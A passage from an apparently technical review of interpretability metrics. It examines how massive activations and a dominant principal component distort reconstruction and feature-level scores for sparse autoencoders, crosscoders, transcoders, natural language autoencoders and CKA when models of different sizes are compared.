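For the two tokens above, this gives 0.04 instead of zero. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times as large and the next layer compensated, δ would be ten times as large and g a tenth as large, so the changes would cancel. They cancel under any invertible linear transformation, so a direction with very high variance counts only as much as the loss depends on it.

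#### From squared gradients to KL divergence

The squared gradient depends on which token actually came next. Averaging instead over the model's own predicted probabilities gives a matrix G, known as the pullback Fisher metric:

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and J describes how the logits (the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities) respond to each coordinate of the activation. For a small error, the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions is approximately

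KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

There is no first-order term because the probabilities add up to 1, so the upward and downward changes in log-probability cancel when weighted by p.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested this formula by making small changes to the activations of 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This is good evidence that the formula works at several sizes, but SAE errors can be much larger than these changes.

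Large errors matter most for massive activations. A small error in a massive activation may leave the attention sink intact and barely affect the loss, in which case the gradient is small. An error large enough to destroy the sink could increase the loss far more than the gradient predicts.

#### What sensitivity weighting leaves uncorrected

The Fisher weight also depends on the model's confidence. With only two possible next tokens, the weight on a change in the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. That is 0.25 when the model gives each token 50%, and 0.09 when it gives one of them 90%. The same logit error therefore counts almost three times as much in the less confident model. If larger models are more confident, that alone could explain part of their apparent advantage.

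Depth also affects the metric. *FishBack* (2026), which uses the Fisher metric to steer models, shows that each layer's metric is a transformation of the next layer's. Small distortions at each layer multiply, so the metric can be far more uneven in the middle of a deep model than in a shallow one. This unevenness is a real property of the model, but it makes the metric harder to estimate reliably.

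The effect of the matrix G on a vector can be computed without storing all of G. *FRInGe* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers, does this by differentiating forwards and then backwards through the model. Most of the computation goes into repeating those derivatives. For scoring an SAE, running the model with the reconstruction in place and measuring the KL divergence directly is usually simpler, and it avoids the small-error approximation. The Fisher metric is more useful for finding which directions cause the damage, or for training.

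Researchers have already put information about the model's output into SAE training. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses gradients to choose which features to activate, and reports that the SAE explains more of the model's output at a given dictionary size and sparsity. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes existing SAEs with an extra loss term, which has to be balanced against squared error. Zaher and colleagues suggest building the Fisher metric into the reconstruction objective, but leave this for future work. All three approaches are meant to improve SAEs rather than to make scores comparable across model sizes.

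#### Longer training on Pythia

Obiohagwu's second post planned to test whether sensitivity-weighted distortion predicts the loss score better than R² does across two Pythia sizes. The run was unfinished when the post appeared. It does, however, give new results from longer training at the middle layer with k = 8:

| Training tokens | SAEs per model | Loss score, 410M minus 70M | R², 410M minus 70M |
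|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | −0.099 | +0.150 |
| 50 million | 1 | +0.018 | +0.108 |
| 100 million | 3 | +0.009 | +0.096 |

The larger model's worse loss score in the original experiment therefore resulted from undertraining. Obiohagwu argues that a distortion remains, because the gap in R² is still about ten times the gap in the loss score. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the two scores have different divisors and equal improvements need not change both by the same amount. However, the steady advantage in R² is consistent with the dominance of PC1 in the larger model.

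### Measuring error after normalization

Another proposal is to apply the model's own normalization step to both the activation and its reconstruction before comparing them. With RMSNorm and all learned weights equal to 1, both vectors have length √d after normalization. The squared error is then

‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖² = 2d(1 − cos(x, x̂))

where N is the normalization. Apart from the factor 2d, this is cosine similarity in another form, so it has the same weakness when a few coordinates are very large.

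Including the learned weights makes the score better reflect what a block receives, but every block has its own weights, and later blocks receive the stream after other blocks have added to it. A researcher must choose which normalization step to use, and the choice could affect models differently. This method takes almost no compute.

Normalizing can change how large a difference in reconstruction error looks, and an absolute gap is hard to interpret without the total error. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares SAEs on a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The standard model's mean squared error was higher by 0.0323 on the original activations and by 0.0112 after each token was scaled to a fixed length. The absolute gap shrank by about two thirds, but it went from about 3% of the standard model's error before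 scaling to about 12% of its final training loss on the scaled activations.

Other work suggests that comparisons within one model are less sensitive to this choice. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared explained variance for several kinds of SAE at one layer, with and without normalizing the activations. The curves had similar shapes either way.

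*SharedSAE* (2026), a tool for image-generating models, also reports FVU on normalized activations, but with the scaling used for its own encoder's input. On that scale, one dictionary shared by four blocks has an FVU of 0.400, compared with 0.492 for separate dictionaries. This score measures how well the SAE does its own task, which can differ from reproducing what the model's next block reads.

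Training an SAE on normalized error also changes what it learns. In Naihin and Stambler's main experiments, which used ordinary squared error for training, the exponent controlling how feature scores depend on activation length was positive. When they trained on normalized error instead, the exponent became negative, so longer activations received lower scores.

### Comparing the corrections

Only content FVU and PC1 bypass have SAE results for several model sizes within one family. Those results cover four Pythia models and two Gemma 2 models. In the table, "whitened error" means full whitening without the added constant.

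| Correction | Invariant to | Not invariant to |
|---|---|---|
| Content FVU | PC1's variance; one scale factor for all activations | A second dominant direction; separate scaling of each token; number of active features |
| PC1 bypass, scored by content FVU | The same, and the SAE no longer spends features on PC1 | The same as content FVU |
| Whitened error | Any invertible linear transformation of the activations | Number of low-variance or noise directions; choice of tokens |
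| Training and scoring without long activations | Lengths of the activations left out, if the mean is recomputed | Cutoff; dominant directions among the remaining tokens |
| Squared-gradient or Fisher weighting | Any invertible linear transformation that later layers undo | The model's confidence and strength; errors too large for the approximation |
| Error after RMSNorm | Length of each activation and of each reconstruction | Large coordinates within a token; choice of normalization step |

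## Do tests of individual features give a fairer comparison?

Tests of individual features avoid dividing by variance, but most of them still favor larger models. A typical test depends on both how clearly the model represents certain concepts and how well the SAE separates them, and larger models usually represent those concepts more clearly. Several tests are also noisy, and SAEs with partly random weights do well on some of them. PC1 can still distort the results by changing which features appear most important.

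### What the tests measure

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more than reconstruction. They ran its eight evaluations on over 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

Sparse probing measures how well a few features identify a concept. A researcher picks the k features whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on them and checks its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether the person in a biography has a particular profession.

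In automated explanation scoring, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. A judge model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate it. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a low score could come from a bad explanation or an uninterpretable feature.

RAVEL tests causal editing by replacing some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A clean edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that people there speak French.

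Two further tests measure disentanglement, or how well different concepts are kept in different features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The researcher zeroes the features most closely linked to gender, then checks how much better the classifier recognizes professions in balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the features linked to one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the others.

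Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve these scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs but scored best on five of the eight evaluations at commonly used sparsity levels. Similarly, the cosine-scored SAEs described earlier identified concepts better than a standard SAE with almost the same explained variance.

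### Larger models are easier to probe

Karvonen and colleagues' warning about comparing SAEBench scores across models applies to TPP, for example. TPP measures changes in accuracy, and a model with weak representations starts from a lower accuracy. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a classifier with 65% accuracy can lose only 15 percentage points before it falls to chance, while one with 95% accuracy can lose 45.

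Model size may affect which SAE design looks best. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions.

Delisle and Tan's probing results help separate the SAE's contribution from the model's. For each of four tasks, they trained classifiers on 20 selected SAE features, 20 random features from the same SAE, and the full activation. The last column shows how far the selected features close the gap between random features and the full activation.

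| Model | 20 selected features (%) | 20 random features (%) | Full activation (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 73.7 | 48.0 | 79.2 | 82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8 | 46.8 | 83.9 | 86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 79.0 | 45.7 | 86.0 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 48.3 | 86.0 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8 | 47.1 | 86.4 | 83 |

From Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, accuracy rises by 5.4 points with the selected features and by 6.8 points with the full activation. The 5.4-point rise alone would suggest a better SAE, but the SAE has improved less than the model.

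The result also depends on the task. Over the same range of sizes, accuracy with the selected features rises by almost ten points for sentiment in film reviews but falls by about one point for news topics.

Scoring against baselines from the same model removes much of the model's advantage, but it again divides by a quantity that differs between models. That quantity, the distance between random features and the full activation, grows by 29% from Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B. This is much less than the 18-fold growth in variance from Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M, but it still affects the comparison. The selected features fall 5.5 points short of the full activation in Pythia-160M and 7.0 points short in Pythia-6.9B, yet they close almost the same share of the gap in both.

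SCR has a similar divisor:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (best accuracy − biased accuracy)

The SCR score divides the accuracy gained by removing features by the gap between the starting accuracy and the best accuracy, which comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose removing the gender features raises accuracy from 60% to 70% in both a small and a large model. If the best accuracy is 80% in the small model and 95% in the large one, their SCR scores are 0.50 and 0.29. Karvonen and colleagues originally wrote that this normalization allows fair comparison across models, but they later warned against such comparisons, which is the safer position.

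### Known features and random baselines

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then looked for the decoder direction closest to each true feature.

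When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, which contribute most to the variance. If larger models represent a larger number of rare concepts, SAEs with equal explained variance could therefore miss different shares of the features. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real models.

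Korznikov and colleagues also compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one baseline, they started from random decoder directions and let training move them only slightly. Its scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs: 0.87 versus 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing.

"Slightly" understates how far the directions can move. Each one only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so this baseline can learn a good deal.

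A stricter baseline keeps the decoder directions completely random. With random directions, a JumpReLU SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. A BatchTopK SAE scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But on sparse probing with a single feature, the random directions matched full training at 0.70.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Such chance matches could favor larger models in Delisle and Tan's comparison, because the dictionaries grow from 3,072 features for Pythia-160M to 16,384 for Pythia-6.9B.

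The choice of random baseline can determine the result. If the baseline in the table above were an SAE with random decoder directions instead of 20 random features, much less of the score might count as a benefit of training.

Another check randomizes the language model itself. Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores were often similar for trained and random Pythia models across a wide range of sizes. Karvonen and colleagues found a clearer difference in Pythia-1B, where SAEs on the trained model generally scored much higher on every test except TPP.

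Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

### How reliable are the scores?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the random seed. Chanin used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be to show a reliable difference. Expanded probing is a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

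| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Expanded probing, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Explanation scoring | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The gap between trained and partly random SAEs on sparse probing is 0.03, which is less than the smallest reliable difference in the table (0.035), so it may be noise. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score.

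Chanin also found that, with 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores got worse as the SAEs trained, so these metrics would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each to see whether the tests could distinguish similar SAEs. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of these were ordinary reconstruction metrics, and the other three were two versions of expanded probing and the combined RAVEL score. Reconstruction error is hard to compare across models, but it is one of the best ways to distinguish similar SAEs on the same model.

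Chanin's tests on artificial data are more favorable to sparse probing than those of Korznikov and colleagues. Across 35 trained SAEs and several controls, probing scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. For TPP with 10 features removed, the correlation was about zero. For SCR, it fell from 0.65 with 10 features removed to −0.64 with 500. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

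However, sparse probing can give two SAEs of quite different quality the same score, because both can be near the ceiling. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features in its range, although the average match with the true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin describes this audit as complementary to the work of Korznikov and colleagues. Neither study tests whether scores are comparable across model sizes.

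### The most important features often don't recur

Researchers often set each feature to zero in turn, measure how much the model's loss rises, and study the features with the largest effect. If these features reflect the model's structure, an SAE trained from a different random start should learn them too.

Delisle and Tan tested this by training several SAEs per model. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction in another SAE. The last column is for SAEs trained with PC1 bypass.

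| Model | All features that recur (%) | Top 50 that recur (%) | Top 50 that recur with bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
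| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

In GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features don't recur in another training run. Of 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would not recur.

With ordinary training, the important features in Pythia seem to become less reproducible as the model grows, with reproducibility falling from 47.5% to 4.0%. Bypass reverses this trend, and reproducibility rises from 81.0% to 95.5%.

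#### How features cancel one another

The cause is that an SAE can build PC1 from many different combinations of features. Suppose PC1 points along the first coordinate and the SAE has to reconstruct (14, 0, 0). It could use one feature that points straight along PC1, with a coefficient of 14. Or it could use two features pointing in the directions (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0), each with a coefficient of 25:

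(7, 24, 0) + (7, −24, 0) = (14, 0, 0)

The two features' sideways parts, 24 and −24, cancel. If a researcher removes one feature, half of PC1 disappears and a much larger sideways error of 24 appears. The total error has a length of 25, so it is longer than the original vector. Both features therefore look extremely important, even though neither represents anything in the text.

A second training run could put the sideways parts in the third coordinate instead, with directions (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96). These would reconstruct PC1 just as well, but each has a cosine of 0.08 with both directions from the first run, far below the threshold of 0.7.

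Real SAEs spread PC1 over more features; Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 of them per model, about 1% of the features in use. To test the explanation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1. This caused 88% to 100% of the original rise in loss in GPT-2, Qwen, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B. The share was lower in Pythia-6.9B (78%) and Llama (71%), so losing part of PC1 itself matters more in those models.

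Another test removed 141 PC1-aligned features from Qwen at once. Most of their sideways parts should then disappear together instead of leaving a large error. As expected, removing only the sideways parts raised the loss by 0.7 nats, while removing only the PC1 parts raised it by 6.1 nats.

TopK training allows this cancellation because it limits the number of active features but not the size of their coefficients. The coefficients in the two-feature solution above add up to 50, compared with 14 for the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of the coefficients in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and content error each changed by less than 1%.

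For an existing SAE, researchers can exclude features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur.

The method of removal also affects the ranking. Delisle and Tan replaced an active feature's value with another positive value of the same feature, instead of setting it to zero. The recurrence rate was then 83% in GPT-2, even without bypass, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

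### Feature selection changes the result

The importance ranking also affects tests that use only top-ranked features. Delisle and Tan scored explanations by how often a judge model ranked a passage that activates the feature above one that does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. For 100 random features, the score rose from 0.72 in Pythia-160M to 0.77 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.81 in Pythia-6.9B. For the 100 top-ranked features, it stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. Bypass raised these scores to between 0.73 and 0.76.

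In a causal editing test, Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and changed their values to make a model switch between a singular and a plural verb. The edit had to work when the subject changed but have no effect when another noun changed.

| Model | Success, ordinary ranking (%) | Success, PC1-aligned features left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0 | 15.6 |
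| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the ordinary ranking, the SAEs seem useless for this task in the three larger Pythia models, but the same ranking gives 77% success in Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant. Changing the ranking shows that the SAE for Pythia-1.4B does have suitable features. The zero for Pythia-6.9B comes from a single SAE, so it could be caused by that SAE or by the model's size.

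Sparse probing avoids this ranking problem because it selects features by their relation to a concept, but it can miss large changes in the SAE. In Qwen, bypass greatly improves reconstruction but raises average probing accuracy with 20 features by only 0.4 points. The average change is less than one point in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested.

One reason may be that these four tasks need only part of the information in the activations. Averaging feature values over a whole text could also hide errors at individual tokens. When the classifier used only the last token, bypass raised accuracy by 2.2 points in Qwen and 5.9 points in Pythia-160M, but still changed it by less than half a point in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

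## Are tools other than sparse autoencoders affected?

Other tools are affected too, but the evidence is uneven. For crosscoders, Delisle and Tan measured the effect of PC1 directly, though only in one model. For measures of layer similarity, there are results at several model sizes, and correcting for long activations reverses one of the trends. For transcoders and natural language autoencoders, most of the expected distortion is inferred from the formulas and has not been tested directly.

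### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, such as two layers of a model. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for each set, so researchers can see which features the sets share. For two sets A and B, the combined score is

FVU = (E_A + E_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where E is the squared error and V the variance on each side. This is an average of the two sides' own FVUs, weighted by variance. Pythia-410M has about 18 times the variance per token of Pythia-70M, so it would carry 95% of the weight in a crosscoder trained on both without rescaling. The combined FVU could be as low as 5% even if the crosscoder did no better than the mean on the smaller model.

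Rescaling each side to the same total variance fixes that imbalance, but the same percentage error outside PC1 would then count about 30 times as much in Llama-3.1-8B as in Qwen-2.5-7B. This is because the variance outside PC1 is about 30 times as large a share of the total in Llama.

Those two effects follow from the formula. Delisle and Tan tested a related effect by training crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, with three random seeds for each pair. They ranked features by how much the squared error rose when each was removed, then checked how many of the top 50 recurred in another run.

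| Pair | Top 50 that recur, one shared scale (%) | Separate scales (%) | PC1 removed (%) | Random direction removed (%) | Content FVU, shared scale (%) | Content FVU, PC1 removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of layer 12 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 3.3 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| Layer 12 and a copy with PC1 doubled | 3.7 | 2.0 | 83.0 | 1.3 | 44.5 | 30.5 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 93.0 | 3.3 | 35.0 | 27.4 |
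| Layer 12, halfway through and at the end of training | 2.7 | 2.0 | 93.0 | 1.3 | 35.6 | 28.3 |

The first principal component (PC1) may be a bigger problem for crosscoders than for SAEs. Removing it cuts the crosscoders' content error by 21% to 31%, compared with about 2% for SAEs on the same model, and raises agreement from 3–4% to 83–93%. Doubling PC1 in one copy raises content error from 36.6% to 44.5%, even though the rest of the activation is unchanged. Scaling each side separately doesn't help, because it shrinks PC1 and everything else on that side by the same factor.

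Researchers using crosscoders also count features that belong to only one side, which they identify by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions. Delisle and Tan called a feature exclusive if one side had more than 90% of the combined length. A feature that both sides shared equally could be counted as exclusive if one side's activations were more than nine times as long as the other's.

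The share of features exclusive to one layer depended heavily on the training penalty. With about 2,700 active features per token, 7.3% of features were exclusive to layer 12 and 20.8% to layer 16. With 63 active features per token, the shares fell to 0.02% and 1.1%, and a slightly different penalty produced no exclusive features. These results come from one model, so they don't show how the problem changes with model size.

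### Transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs. Researchers replace every MLP block with a transcoder to build a replacement model, which they use for circuit tracing (working out which features led to a particular output).

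Transcoders are also usually scored by FVU, but the divisor is the variance of the MLP block's output. Massive activations should distort this score less than they distort residual-stream scores, because only a few blocks write or cancel them. If two such blocks had an FVU of 0.5% and all the others 20%, the average over layers would be 17.8% in an 18-layer model and 19.4% in a 62-layer one. The claim that the distortion is smaller is an inference from how massive activations arise, and measuring content FVU for transcoders at several model sizes would test it.

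*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported a normalized error of about 11.5% for a transcoder trained on an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for one trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and the second had 30 million, with 235 active. The larger model looks almost twice as hard to reconstruct, but the two figures can't show whether size is the reason, because the number of features relative to model size may also differ.

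Normalized error can also mislead when comparing transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on two image models, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, with the same sparsity setting. In the part of each model that processes the image, normalized error was 0.04–0.23 for FLUX and 0.013–0.062 for SD3.5. But the SD3.5 transcoders used 867 to 2,986 active features, compared with 137 to 584 for FLUX. The training objective scaled the reconstruction error to the size of the MLP output but did not scale the sparsity penalty. SD3.5's feature activations were about a tenth as large as FLUX's, so the penalty restrained them less.

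#### When FVU and predictions disagree

Ranking tools by FVU can also give a different order from ranking them by how much they change the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and added a learned linear map to the output. Across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, this version had a higher FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the original model. They trained the map partly to reduce KL divergence, which may give this version an advantage over transcoders trained only to reconstruct outputs.

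Model design also affects KL divergence. Gemma 3 applies an extra normalization step after each MLP block, and its transcoders have higher KL divergence than those for Llama and Qwen at similar sparsity.

Fixed dictionary width also affects comparisons across model sizes. In Gemma 3, the share of transcoder features that closely match a single neuron rises from 3.6% in the 1B model to 17.7% in the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary stays the same width. But the number of neurons per layer only triples while the share grows almost fivefold, so the fixed width may not explain the whole increase.

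#### Completeness and replacement scores

Circuit tracing represents a computation as a graph of features, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoder misses. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two main scores for such graphs:

- **Completeness** is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.
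- **Replacement** is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node at all.

The replacement and completeness scores don't divide by variance, so a large PC1 can't inflate them the way it inflates R². But the replacement score depends on path length. Ameisen and colleagues scale the influences entering each node to add up to 1, then multiply them along each path. If 80% of the influence at every step avoids error nodes, a path of n steps keeps 0.8ⁿ of it. A deeper model with longer paths could therefore get a lower replacement score even if its completeness score is the same.

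Their comparison of ordinary transcoders with cross-layer transcoders fits this explanation. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, which shortens the paths.

| Tool | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement | Completeness raised to the path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

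The match is only suggestive, because the path lengths come from a different example prompt. Replacement also varies more than completeness in *Cross-Layer TopK*, which compares ways of dividing active features among the layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With 360 active features per token, letting the number vary between layers instead of selecting features layer by layer raises replacement from 0.577 to 0.617, but completeness only from 0.894 to 0.902.

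A shorter path can also misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on a small artificial model with known circuits. The transcoder could represent a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behavior but not its computation. A higher replacement score could come from the same kind of shortcut.

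Counting how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original requires no divisor. In Ameisen and colleagues' test, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the model's prediction on 50% of prompts. But they kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so a stronger model would be tested on a different and probably harder set.

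### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, introduced the method. One copy of the model writes a description of under 500 tokens, and a second, shortened copy converts it back into a vector. The main score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus FVU.

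They scale every activation to length 1 before computing the error. In early experiments on Gemma-3-27B, rare activations of extreme length had caused some very large errors.

Scaling to length 1 gives the divisor a simple form. For unit vectors h with mean h̄,

average of ‖h − h̄‖² = 1 − ‖h̄‖²

and ‖h̄‖² is the average cosine similarity between two random activations. If that average is 0.5, the divisor is 0.5, and a squared error of 0.05 gives an FVE of 90%. If it is 0.9, the same error gives an FVE of only 50%. Activations that mostly point the same way therefore lower FVE, whereas massive activations raise the R² of an SAE scored on raw activations. This follows from the formula, and its size in the models below is unknown.

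#### Comparing FVE with an SAE's score

NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Pythia-1.4B explains 99.1% of the variance overall, but only 77% of the variance outside PC1. An NLA's FVE is closer in kind to the second figure, so comparing it with the first makes the NLA look worse than it should. A fair comparison would score both tools on the same unit-length activations from the same layer of the same model.

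#### Comparing FVE between models

The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than either Haiku model's NLA throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training budgets differed and the results are not a controlled comparison across model sizes. Opus may also represent the tested information more clearly, as larger models often do in probing tests.

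Even with equal budgets, the effect of model size would be hard to isolate. An NLA consists of copies of the model it describes, so a larger model also gets a larger tool. The limit on description length, like a fixed k in an SAE, stays the same and could lower the score for a model that represents more at once.

Training length also has a large effect on FVE, which grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. On Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during the main stage of training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.70 for an NLA on a Qwen model, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version, and attributes the difference to training on a fifth as much data.

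Layer depth is easier to match across models. The Claude NLAs use a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, and *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives similar positions for two open models, layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 53 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

*Exploring generalization in NLAs* adds a useful baseline by rebuilding activations from shuffled descriptions, meaning descriptions of other texts. The gap between the real and shuffled scores measures how much a description conveys about its own text, beyond the general shape of the layer's activations. Reporting this gap for each model would make comparisons easier to interpret, though it wouldn't remove the differences in training and tool size.

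### CKA and other similarity measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two layers or two models are in their responses to the same inputs. It runs from 0 to 1. Let λᵢ be the variance of principal component i in the first set of activations, μⱼ the variance of component j in the second, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between them. Linear CKA, the common version, can then be written as

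CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so dominant directions affect it even more than they affect FVU. Suppose PC1 holds 90% of the variance in each of two layers, and ten other components hold 1% each. CKA is 0.999 if the layers agree only on PC1, and 0.001 if they agree on everything except PC1.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, avoids this by ignoring the variance of each direction. But like whitening, it therefore gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones.

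#### Effective depth across model sizes

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured how CKA distorts this kind of comparison. The researchers averaged the activations in each of 10,000 passages, computed CKA between layers, and combined the results into an "effective depth", which measures how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. They compared this depth with 2L/(L + 1), the value for a model with L layers whose updates to the stream are unrelated. A positive gap means that the layers are more similar than they would be in such a model.

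Of the 16 models in the main comparison, only Gemma-3-12B had a negative gap, at −17%. Every control made the gap positive, between 27% and 42%. The table shows three of the four controls for the families with several sizes and a clear effect.

| Model | Ordinary gap (%) | Second token only (%) | Tokens scaled to length 1 (%) | PC1 removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 28.3 | −6.5 | 30.1 | 20.0 |
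| Pythia-160M | 27.4 | 22.1 | 33.7 | 27.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 23.7 | 8.7 | 38.4 | 34.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 23.0 | 13.7 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.0 | 14.1 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.1 | 37.0 | 43.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 43.6 | 34.6 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 | 16.4 | 44.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.4 | 16.4 | 44.3 | 38.4 |
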